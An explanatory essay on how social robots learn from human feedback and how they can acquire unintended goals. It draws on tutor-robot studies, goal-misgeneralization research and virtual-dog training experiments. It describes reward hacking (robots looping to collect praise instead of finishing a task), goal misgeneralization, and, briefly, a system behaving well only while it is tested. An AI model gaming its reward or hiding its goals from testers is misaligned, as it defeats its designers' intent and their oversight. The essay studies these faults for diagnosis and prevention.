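# Whether a robot that learns from people can acquire goals its designers did not intend

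## How robots learn from the people around them

A social robot is one that deals mainly with people, such as a tutor, a companion or a receptionist. Many social robots, like many chatbots, change their behaviour according to how people react to them. The reaction may be praise, a correction, a rating, an example to copy, or simply how long somebody stays in the conversation. Engineers build robots this way because they cannot foresee every household and classroom. Breazeal (2009) argued in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* that personal robots will have to learn tasks and preferences while in use, from people with little expertise in the technology.

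Designers choose what the robot should achieve, but the people around it supply much of what it learns from. The robot could therefore become good at achieving something nobody asked for. Whether this can happen depends on what changes inside the robot when people react to it, for example by smiling or pushing its arm away.

### One exchange with a reading tutor

Tega is a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear, which the MIT Media Lab built for young children. *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-month study of Tega in Boston-area schools with children aged four to six, all of them bilingual or still learning English. Once a week, the robot told a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked the child questions during the story, and then invited the child to retell it. Commercial software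 used video of the child's face to estimate how animated the child was.

Suppose the robot reads a child a sentence that contains a word she does not know, "clamor", but whose grammar is at about her level. Her face is fairly lively, in the third of four bands that the researchers set from her usual range. The robot asks a question and she answers. Later, when she retells the story, she uses "clamor" in a phrase of similar difficulty. The researchers' formula combines these into one number. Answering with her face in the third band earns 75 points for engagement (25 per band; without an answer, the same face would have earned −50). The new word, in grammar at her level, earns 100 points for learning. The two scores are weighted equally, so the total is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 100 = 87.5.

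That total is the *reward*. A learning signal is anything that adjusts the robot, and a reward is one expressed as a number that training is designed to increase. The word is a little misleading, since nothing pleasant happens to the robot when a formula uses the number to update a table.

The software sorts each moment into one of 20 states, according to whether the child answered, whether she needed prompting, how long her answer was and how lively her face is. It sorts each sentence the robot might read into one of six kinds, with familiar or unfamiliar words and with easy, matching or hard grammar. For each of the 120 combinations, the table holds an estimate of how much reward follows. Each update moves the estimate part of the way to a new value. Park and colleagues set that fraction at 1 ÷ (1 + earlier visits), with a floor of one eighth. If this combination had come up three times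 before, the fraction would be a quarter. Leaving later rewards aside, an estimate of 20 (an invented figure) would then move a quarter of the way to 87.5, reaching about 37.

The change has no visible effect until the robot next chooses a book for this child, when it is slightly more likely to pick a story with many sentences of that kind. In the first sessions, the robot favours stories with kinds of sentence it has seldom tried with her. From about the fifth session, it relies mostly on its estimates.

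A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it perceives into what it does. Here the policy is the table plus a tendency to favour high entries, while in larger robots it is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by having the robot try actions, collect rewards and shift towards the actions that brought more reward.

The tutor appeared to work in this study. On a test of the target words, children with the personalised robot got 51% wrong, compared with 61% for children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum and 75% for children with no robot. However, each group had only 20-odd children, and the policies were still changing when the sessions ended.

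### Later rewards and predicted ratings

The calculation above left out the future. A hard sentence might bore the child now and pay off in her retelling next month, so most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, with a *discount factor*, written γ, that says how much a reward one step later counts against the same reward now. The policy is then adjusted by

total = reward now + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

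When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value when γ is 0.9 and about 90% when γ is 0.99. To update the tutor's table, the method adds γ times the best estimate for the *next* state to the reward received. If γ were 0.9 and that best estimate were 40, the target in the example would rise from 87.5 to 123.5, and the entry would move to about 46 instead of 37. A sentence can therefore gain value because of the state it leaves the child in. Park and colleagues do not report a value for γ, so readers cannot tell how much weight their tutor gave to later rewards.

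Some reward formulas are short enough to write by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for a tactful reply or a comforting gesture, and asking a person to score every attempt would take far too long. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict what rating a person would give. They then train the robot's policy to earn high predicted ratings.

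The ratings are often comparisons. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, presents choices between two performances as a way to learn from people who lack expertise in the task. In the usual version, the reward model scores each performance and uses the difference between the scores to predict how likely people are to prefer one over the other. If one performance scores a point higher, the model predicts that about 73% of people will prefer it. Once the reward model is in place, its wrong predictions affect the policy as strongly as its right ones.

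### Reward, inference and memory

One way for a robot to learn from people is to treat their reactions as reward, as Tega's designers did. This method can be very simple. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had a robot guess which of three pictured animals a person meant by a word such as "reptile". The robot strengthened the link between the word and its concept by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when told it was right, and weakened the link by the same amount when told it was wrong. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes how researchers taught the robot Nexi to navigate using human feedback as the only source of training.

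A robot can instead treat what people do as *evidence of what they want*. Picture a robot arm carrying a mug high above a table, and an owner who presses it downwards. A reward learner would need a score for the high path. An inferring robot compares the path it had planned with the path the push produced, and assumes that the person prefers the second. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction in just these terms, as a change to a stretch of behaviour that makes it better than the original. Typically the robot scores paths by a weighted sum of features (height, speed, distance from people), so it raises the weights of whatever the corrected path has more of, and plans again. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the case in which the person rearranges the objects and leaves the arm alone. A demonstration gives similar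 evidence, on the assumption that the person showed the best way to do the task. (Some systems skip the inference and train the policy to copy the demonstration directly.)

A robot can also learn through *memory*, by storing a fact that a fixed model reads later. Tega also keeps a list of known words for each child, which starts with the thousand most basic English words and grows with every new word the child uses. Once a child has said "clamor", sentences containing it count as familiar, and the robot may pick different books for her even if no entry in the table has changed.

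Reward learning changes the robot's policy. Inference changes the robot's estimate of what the person wants, and therefore the policy it plans or trains from that estimate. Memory changes only the policy's inputs, so someone can undo a bad change by deleting the stored note responsible, which they can usually read first. If a conversation has already changed the policy, deleting the recording of it does not reverse the change.

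Memory can also be risky, because it can change a robot's behaviour without changing its policy. Suppose a companion robot stores the note "she talks longer when her daughter comes up", and a capable language model reads that note before every conversation. The robot may then steer the conversation towards her daughter every evening. How it uses the note depends on what the fixed model already learned to do with such facts.

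### When the learning happens

Some robots do all their learning before release. Dey (2025), in *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence*, cites Gato and RT-1, two large robot-control models from 2022. If a person changes the instruction halfway through a task, Gato cannot respond to the change unless somebody resets or retrains it, and neither model keeps a lasting record of a user's preferences.

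Developers retrain other robots periodically by gathering data from many users, training a new version and sending it out. This leaves time to test the new version, but it also means that one household's reactions can change the robot in another. Training on pooled data also may not adapt a robot to each user. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots in autism therapy, describes a system that learned from the data of all the children in the experiments and so did not adapt to any particular child.

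Tega kept learning while in use, updating a separate table for each child after each retelling. No one can test in advance the exact policy a child will encounter next week, because it depends partly on her behaviour this week. The data are also limited, since three months of stories gave about 423 learning steps per child, fewer than four per table entry.

The phrase "it learns your habits" on a product page describes an effect without identifying the mechanism, so it tells a buyer little. A stored list of preferences, yearly retraining on everybody's conversations and a policy that changes every night can all lead a robot to suggest the right song at bedtime. Even MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory, writes this way for the public. Its page about the Tega project, *Storytelling and Reading*, says that robots "get smarter and smarter every time they tell and listen to stories". A parent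 can look up the paper on that project, but a buyer would have to ask the maker whether using the robot changes its model or only the model's input, whose data go into the model, and whether anyone tests the result before it reaches the home.

Research is moving towards robots that keep learning while in use. In a 2026 Viewpoint in the journal *Science Robotics*, Dey, Riener and Dosen proposed robots that learn with people and with other robots, "not merely for them". Their design, which is a proposal rather than a working machine, includes a model of each partner, adaptation to local norms and a "trust-aware" memory. In a 2026 *Nautilus* interview, "How to Build a Trustworthy Robot", Dey described trust as growing out of a remembered history of successes, failures and preferences. She wants robots to start with controlled teaching and only then go into the world and retrain on what they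 meet there. She conceded that designers do not control what a robot learns from at that stage, and called for human supervision of that data.

### From the intended goal to the robot's words

In any of these robots, four things follow from one another and are easy to run together:

intended goal → learning signal → learned behaviour → what the robot says

The intended goal is what the designers say the robot should bring about. An earlier Tega study, by Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), shows how the reward can differ from that goal. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* describes a tablet game meant to teach preschool children Spanish words, with the robot as a supportive teammate. The robot's reward was 0.4 × pleasant expression + 0.6 × engagement, both read from the child's face and scaled from 0 to 100. Whether the child's last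 answer was right helped to define the state but did not count toward the reward. This was a sensible design, since a discouraged child stops attending to the lesson, but a child who looked happy and engaged while learning nothing would also have produced a high reward. Pleasant expression rose among the nine children who had the adapting robot and fell among the nine who had a fixed one. The researchers reported no such comparison for words learned. The 2019 tutor, from the same laboratory, based half its reward on learning.

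The feedback people give can also change in response to the robot, so a thumbs-up in the tenth week may mean something different from one in the first. Breazeal found that people continually adjust their teaching to the learner, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) cites experiments in which feedback and the learner's policy influenced each other.

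When a robot fails to learn what it should from people's signals, the cause is often a lack of relevant experience. Gordon and colleagues noticed that their robot never met a child whose bad mood lasted, so its responses to unhappy children stayed as the designers had first set them. A robot can also learn the wrong rule from correct rewards if the right rule would have earned the same rewards in every situation it met.

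What a robot says may not reflect how it learns or chooses its actions. In the Spanish game, the robot could yawn and play a recording of "I'm tired". It did so when the table favoured that action or when the software was trying out alternatives, and neither had anything to do with fatigue. Robots that speak through a language model compose new sentences, which sound much more like reports of an internal state. In some designs, however, a separate learned policy picks the strategy and the language model only supplies the wording. The language model may have no access to the numbers behind that choice.

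## Telling an unintended goal from an unintended habit

Suppose a robot reading tutor ends every lesson by asking for one more story, even when the child already knows the day's words, and its designers never wanted this. The request may be a habit, a closing line that the robot picked up in training and repeats whatever happens. Or it may be one of several things the robot does in pursuit of a goal, keeping children in their seats. The robot's own explanation would be weak evidence either way, so an observer has to judge from its behaviour.

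Whether the behaviour is a goal or a habit affects how to fix it. A programmer can delete a closing line, but if training has favoured long sessions in general, the robot can still prolong them in other ways.

### A definition based on behaviour

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call behaviour *consistent with a goal* in some setting if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. Under their definition, the system need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. A vacuum cleaner that reliably ends up at its charger therefore behaves consistently with the goal of charging.

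Behaviour can be consistent with several goals. Suppose every training session with a robot tutor ended before the child had mastered the words, so that more time always meant more learning. A tutor that kept going could have been trying to teach the words or to make sessions long. The two goals lead to different actions only when a child masters the words early, so an observer needs to see such a session to tell them apart.

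Shah and colleagues set three conditions for their examples. First, the system must behave well in training and then badly in a new setting, with no further training in between. Second, it must visibly keep its skills in the new setting. Third, an observer must be able to name a non-trivial task that the system now performs nearly as well as possible.

Many failures do not meet these conditions. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so there was no goal to attribute to it. The same agent did pursue an unintended goal when it skilfully followed a guide to the spheres in the wrong order. Its skill made the outcome worse, because it lost far more points than it would have by standing still.

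Showing that a system has kept its skills takes some work. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could have done the *intended* task in the new setting. A tutor that cannot tell when a child has learned a word does not meet this requirement, however long its sessions run.

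Another check is to measure success at the suspected goal directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper on training methods, does this with a maze game in which a mouse collects keys that open chests. The test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had probably put too much weight on collecting them. The pattern in the key counts mirrored the pattern in the scores, which suggests that the mouse still had its skills and was using them to collect keys.

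An agent can pursue an unintended goal only partly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it ate fewer apples, the only things that earned points. It still ate some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields.

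### Habits, goals and flexible pursuit

Psychologists have long separated habits from goal-directed action. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work as showing that habits are relatively insensitive to the value of their outcomes, while goal-directed actions are chosen for what they bring about. In one classic test, an experimenter makes food worthless to a rat by feeding it until it is full, then watches whether it still presses the lever that delivers food.

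For robots, it helps to distinguish three grades:

- An *unintended habit* is a fixed response nobody wanted, which does not adapt when it stops working.
- An *unintended goal* is an outcome nobody intended that the robot's competent behaviour consistently serves, also in new situations.
- *Flexible pursuit* is the stronger case, in which the robot finds another way to the same outcome when someone or something blocks the usual way.

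The definition from Shah and colleagues does not require a system to pursue its goal flexibly, and some of their examples would be hard to tell from habits. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asks the user for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, where nothing is missing, the model asked "What's 6?" and then answered 8. They describe the unintended goal as querying the user at least once before answering, but a fixed rule of asking first would produce the same conversation. Nobody blocked the question, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have found another way to get a reply.

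*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes behaviour closer to flexible pursuit. Eko, a software agent in a virtual island world, regularly finished its outings at the centre of the island. When it snagged on a marker it had just planted on its usual route back, it took a nine-command detour across the island and still finished at the centre. Flexible pursuit need not last, however. Eko also placed a block against a ledge and walked at the ledge four times, returned to the same aim twice more by throwing rocks and piling up debris, and then dropped it for good. This is an account of one agent, not a controlled test, but it includes what a tester should look for, the same outcome reached by different means.

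Persistence alone is weaker evidence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build a tower of 15 simulated blocks. The tower fell when it reached a preset height, and the model could then give up or start again. Rebuilding shows persistence, but a model could rebuild the same way each time out of habit. In a related task, where models could measure a block as often as they liked, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same command. The researchers acknowledge that counting measurements does not separate deliberate behaviour from habit.

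Their main measure separates effort from ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In an invented example, a model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated the best score a model's skills would allow by testing each skill separately. Every model they tested, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. A system can therefore have the skills for its assigned goal and still fail at it without pursuing any other goal. The measure also doesn't cover unintended goals, because it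 applies only to goals that somebody wrote in the prompt.

Another recent method grades how stable a system's goal is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests, describes this protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, who took their idea of intention partly from American case law. A purely reactive system gets level 0 for purpose. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets level 1, so a robot could describe its aims fluently and still score only one level above a purely reactive one. Keeping a goal within a single context or over a short period earns level 2.

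### Whether a goal has to be inside the robot

Some researchers think that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal and guides what it does. They have good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, because two systems can behave identically in every test and still differ in the next situation. For example, a machine could in principle pass any finite test by looking up each response in an enormous table, and a system with a harmful goal could behave well for as long as that served the goal.

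In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through small grid mazes towards a goal square. They then trained *probes*, small programs that try to read specific information from the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions.

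On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Those moves look aimless from behaviour alone, but many look like sensible steps towards a misplaced target when checked against the model's internal map.

But a probe may read information that the model does not use. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Changing single layers at the points where they had read the map had no effect. Only changing all layers together at particular points in the text had an effect. They leave open whether the map influences the moves, and they studied one model in one kind of maze.

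The best reply to the internal view is that the harm does not depend on the mechanism. If a robot tutor prolongs lessons by whatever means it has, a parent has the same problem whether or not a probe can find a representation of "long lesson" inside it. Internal evidence is most valuable where behavioural tests may be unreliable, for example when a robot might act differently while someone is testing it.

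The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite approach. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a true believer in the full sense. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

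The usual objection is that this strategy attributes goals too readily. Dennett himself applied it to clams and thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground. We can answer the objection by asking whether the goal predicts anything that a simpler description would miss. "It turns off the boiler at 20 degrees" covers everything a thermostat does, so adding a desire for warmth predicts nothing more. A robot that lengthens lessons in six different ways, depending on the child, is harder to describe without mentioning lesson length.

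*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calculates how probable a path through a small grid would be if it came from an *agent*, which heads for some goal square, or from a *device*, which follows a rule not aimed at any goal. When a policy reliably went to where the goal used to be, the calculated probability that it was an agent was above 99.9%. For a policy that had memorised one route and broke down when the researchers moved its starting point, the probability was about 7%. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large and complex environments.

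*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, offers a related score for how well a candidate goal predicts behaviour. A policy that reliably defeats the goal can score as high as one that achieves it, since neither result looks accidental. A tester would therefore also have to check whether the policy achieves the goal or defeats it.

A more radical position is that talk of goals adds nothing to a complete list of what a robot does in every situation. On this view, "it is trying to prolong the lesson" only redescribes what is on the list. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this position in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score depends on the model the observer used to describe the system.

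The paper's main example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Ordinary behaviour in the maze doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so the observer has to decide how finely to describe the goal. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so the mouse's behaviour is no evidence of whether it wants cheese. Similarly, a tutor whose lessons end on a fixed timer cannot change their length, so its behaviour is no evidence of whether it wants them to be longer or shorter.

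Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that looking inside a network can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether another program could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But this is weak evidence against the maze study, because Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a single model as it worked, which is much easier to interpret than the raw weights of many models.

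The best reply to the radical position is that nobody has a complete list of what the robot does in every situation. A tester has seen it in a few hundred situations and has to predict the next one. "It repeats this sentence at the end of a lesson" and "it prolongs lessons" fit the same records, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot will do if the sentence stops prolonging lessons. Attributing a goal to the robot is useful because it gives the tester a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations. They are right that some choices of wording remain arbitrary. Until a test separates "longer lessons" from "more of the child's attention", an observer has no grounds for preferring either description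 of the goal.

### Four diagnoses for the same fault

A tutor that keeps going after the child has learned the words could have any of four faults, and each needs a different repair.

*Incompetence* means that the robot lacks an ability it needs. For example, its speech recognition may often fail on young children's voices, so it never registers that they know the words. Solving this problem would take better speech recognition rather than a new reward.

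*Copied content* means that the robot reproduces something from its training material. A tutor that speaks through a language model might say "Don't go yet!" because characters in stories say it, even if nobody rewarded it for prolonging a lesson. The fix is to change the material or the instructions the model works from. Arghal and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this. They put a useless key in some of their mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those mazes went towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned the common association between keys and progress in games, but they did not test this.

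In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, a flawed learning signal lets the robot earn a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. If the tutor was rewarded for minutes of conversation, we would expect training to produce long lessons. The designers need to change the signal.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the feedback is correct but the robot learns a wrong goal from it, because the right and wrong goals looked alike in training. A tutor rewarded only for words learned could learn a wrong goal this way if no child in training ever finished early. The designers can address this by adding the missing situations to training, without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing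 the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Specification gaming starts with a gap between the intended goal and the learning signal, and goal misgeneralization with a gap between the learning signal and the learned behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling them apart by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. Suppose the tutor prolongs a lesson by ten minutes and the child learns nothing new. If the reward is one point per minute, the extra time earns ten points, which suggests specification gaming. If the reward is one point per new word, it earns none, which suggests goal misgeneralization, provided the robot is otherwise competent.

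The check needs a record of what the feedback was, and that can be missing or unclear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned a wrong goal from good feedback, or the feedback itself may have been at fault. The people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer to a refusal. One of the model's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues leave the diagnosis open. A household robot would pose the same problem if its maker kept no record of the reactions it learned from.

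### An invented test of a reading tutor

The following test and its figures are invented. A robot tutor gives fifteen-minute lessons, and its designers want it to add time only if the child has not yet mastered the day's words. Testers watch 120 lessons. The tutor extends 36 of the 40 lessons in which the child has mastered the words by the fifteenth minute, and 37 of the 40 in which she has not. In the remaining 40, an adult tells the tutor to stop, and it stops in 39.

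The result of 37 out of 40 is what the designers wanted, so it is not a sign of trouble by itself. It does rule out a tutor that cannot extend a lesson or does so only occasionally.

If the tutor extended lessons only when the child needed more practice, it would have extended almost none of the 40 lessons in which the child had already mastered the material, but it extended 36. That is a rate of 90%, compared with 92.5% when the child had not mastered the material, a difference of one lesson. With samples this small, the true difference could be as large as about 15 percentage points, but the designers wanted a difference close to 100.

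Incompetence could still explain the longer lesson, because the tutor may have misheard the child and failed to record that she has mastered the words. If its stored list of words she knows is correct and it extends the lesson anyway, mishearing does not explain the extension. The testers should also check whether a little retraining is enough to make the tutor finish on time.

The tutor stopped when told to in 39 of 40 trials, which rules out a fault that leaves it unable to stop, such as a software loop. The result also counts against the idea that the tutor prolongs lessons no matter what. But it is compatible with both an unintended goal and a habit. A robot can favour long lessons when nobody interferes and still obey a command, and it can make a fixed closing request out of habit while also having a fixed response to "stop". The recording of the single failure is worth checking, and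 40 trials are too few to exclude a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

The testers now examine how the tutor extended those 36 lessons. If it always offered another story, using the same sentence and the same book even with children who disliked the book, a habit is the simpler explanation. If it offered dinosaurs to one child and jokes to another, and each offer suited the child, it varied its behaviour in a way that helped prolong the lessons, which a fixed response would not do.

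Next, the testers block the tutor's usual way of prolonging a lesson. In 40 new lessons with children who have mastered the words, the tutor cannot open another story after the fifteenth minute. It can still start a word game, ask questions or say goodbye slowly. The testers have confirmed beforehand that it is able to do all of these, and have counted how often it does them when stories are available, so that they can recognise a change.

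| What the tutor does without stories | What this would mean |
|---|---|
| Ends 38 of 40 lessons on time | No flexible pursuit. If its earlier offers were always the same, this was a habit. If they suited each child, it may have an unintended goal with only one learned means. |
| Keeps offering stories that it cannot open | An unintended habit, since the response does not adapt when it stops working. |
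| Extends 31 of 40 lessons with games, questions or slow goodbyes, which it rarely used for this before | Flexible pursuit of longer lessons, or of something that comes with them. |
| Freezes, or acts without any pattern | Incompetence in the new situation, and no evidence about a goal. |

If the tutor always switches to the same word game, the testers should block that too, because the game could be a second habit that takes over when the first one fails. They also need to rule out that the tutor is copying its language model's training text, which may include many scenes in which a character who cannot tell another story suggests a game. They can check this by repeating the test with an otherwise identical tutor that never received the rewards. If that tutor prolongs lessons just as often, the rewards are not the cause.

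Even the 31 extended lessons would not show what the tutor's behaviour is aimed at, because a longer lesson also brings more smiles and more conversation. Langosco and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with CoinRun, where the agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall passable, and the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. For the tutor, the testers could have the child leave the room at the fifteenth minute while the lesson clock keeps running. If the tutor falls silent or ends the lesson, its behaviour probably depends on the child's presence or reactions. If it keeps asking questions after its camera has registered that she is gone, recorded minutes are the better explanation.

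## When praise and scolding are treated as reward

Someone who says "good" halfway through a task usually means "that was the right step", but software that treats praise as reward only adds it to a total and adjusts the policy to increase such totals. If the robot can earn more praise by repeating part of the task than by finishing it, training will favour the repetition. This can happen even though praise looks like a safer learning signal than minutes of conversation, because the person who gives it has watched what the robot did.

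Ng, Harada and Russell described such loops in a 1999 paper on giving learners extra rewards along the way. A loop can form even if the trainer makes no obvious mistake, since every piece of praise in it can be deserved.

### Why the robot does not finish

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to a table and is one step away. Its owner says "good" whenever it moves towards the table, and the software records each "good" as a reward of 1. If the robot takes the last step and puts the cup down, the owner says "good" once and then stops giving feedback, so the robot receives a total reward of 1 for finishing.

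The robot could also step back and then forward again. Call the feedback for stepping back *b*, which is 0 if the owner says nothing and negative if she scolds. The step forward earns another 1, but it comes one step later, so it counts only γ times as much (γ is the discount factor). If the robot goes back and forth for ever, it earns

b + γ + γ²b + γ³ + … = (b + γ) ÷ (1 − γ²)

Each round trip adds b + γ. It takes two steps, so each trip counts γ² times as much as the one before.

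| Discount factor γ | Feedback for stepping back | Total for looping | Total for finishing | Behaviour with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | Finishing |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.74 | 1 | Looping |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.11 | 1 | Looping |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.53 | 1 | Finishing |

When γ is 0.9 and the owner is silent, putting the cup down earns the robot one last "good" but gives up future praise worth 4.74. A robot that learns to maximise this reward therefore never puts the cup down. When γ is 0.5, later praise counts for so little that putting the cup down earns more. The two choices earn the same when γ is about 0.62.

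Scolding helps only if it is harsh enough. A scolding of −0.5 is too weak, because the next "good" more than makes up for it. It has to be stronger than −0.71 when γ is 0.9, and stronger than −0.97 when γ is 0.99, which nearly cancels the praise. The owner could also make finishing worth more than 4.74, or cut her praise for ordinary steps to less than 0.21. Any of these would work, but she would have to think of her reactions as a system of rewards, which few people do when they say "good" to a robot.

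This is specification gaming by the test in the previous section, because the bad behaviour scores well on the reward the robot was trained with. The robot may be perfectly able to put the cup down.

### How people trained virtual dogs

The loop matters only if people give feedback of this kind. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, and the dogs had to stay off the other four tiles, which were garden. Each of 24 dogs made one move, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The moves covered every possible step, so the researchers could add up the feedback a dog would receive on any route.

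They were most interested in a six-step round trip in which the dog follows the path for three steps, turns off into the garden and walks back through it to the start. The average feedback for this trip was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A dog that maximised reward, and cared enough about later rewards, would have kept trampling the garden. Participants also seemed to understand that a dog might accept some scolding in return for more praise, since about nine in ten said that it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

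Most participants fell into two groups of 17 each. One group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other praised any step along the path, even one leading away from the house. In the cup example, the second style makes b equal to 1, so looping yields more reward than finishing at any discount factor above 0. Only one participant's feedback would suit a learner that maximises reward.

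*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of whether the mixture of treats and words on the slider had confused people. Forty participants used a scale of purely physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used a scale of purely verbal ones. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback that contained a profitable loop, as did 35 in the verbal group.

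People who train the same learner many times do praise it less as it improves, but the change is slow, and a robot that updates after every reaction could have learned the round trip long before then. In the 2015 paper, 37 other people trained one dog over eight "game days", with its behaviour scripted to improve whatever they did. On the last day, the dog walked the round trip. The average total was smaller, at +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave a positive total. When the 2019 study gave the dog seven perfect days before the round trip, the average fell to +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps on the way still averaged about 0.43.

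In the most direct test, Ho and colleagues had people train programs that really learned. They ran three versions with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with a virtual four-year-old. Each participant trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four programs maximised reward, while two treated each response as evidence of which action the trainer considered right. All six learned to stay on the path, but participants were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as evidence. The other four tended to collect praise on the path without finishing the task.

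The researchers found no sign that participants cut their praise more for the programs exploiting it. They also had less success with programs that planned ahead using a map of the garden than with those that learned by trial and error. Better planning made it easier to find the loop that exploited praise. This suggests that a more capable robot could be harder to train with praise if it treats praise as reward.

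In simulations, an artificial trainer taught the task to all six reward-maximising programs by giving a high reward for entering the house and punishing both backward steps and steps into the garden. The difficulty therefore came from the combination of the feedback people gave and the way the programs used it.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly to communicate. Another possible explanation is that people do mean to create incentives but are bad at it. They note in their 2019 paper that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. Still, someone trying to set incentives could have reduced the praise once the learner was visibly going round in circles, and participants generally did not. The reward totals are wrong under both explanations, so the practical conclusion for a robot's designer is the same.

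It is much less certain how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers chose the garden's layout so that sensible-looking feedback would create a loop, and nobody in these experiments trained a physical robot.

### Generous, early and fading praise

People also tend to give more positive than negative feedback. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, linked this bias to "positive circuits", which appear when a learner gives substantial weight to later rewards in a task that ends at a goal. In the cup example, a generous owner rarely scolds hard enough to make b strongly negative.

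Trainers also use praise to encourage what they want next, as Thomaz and Breazeal described in their 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Suppose the owner wants the robot to go to the table and says "good" as it turns that way. The software credits the praise to the turn that has just happened, so the robot can earn praise again by turning away and back, without moving closer.

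Even when people praise something the robot has already done, it can credit the praise to the wrong action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) estimate that people usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to give feedback. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time the feedback arrived.

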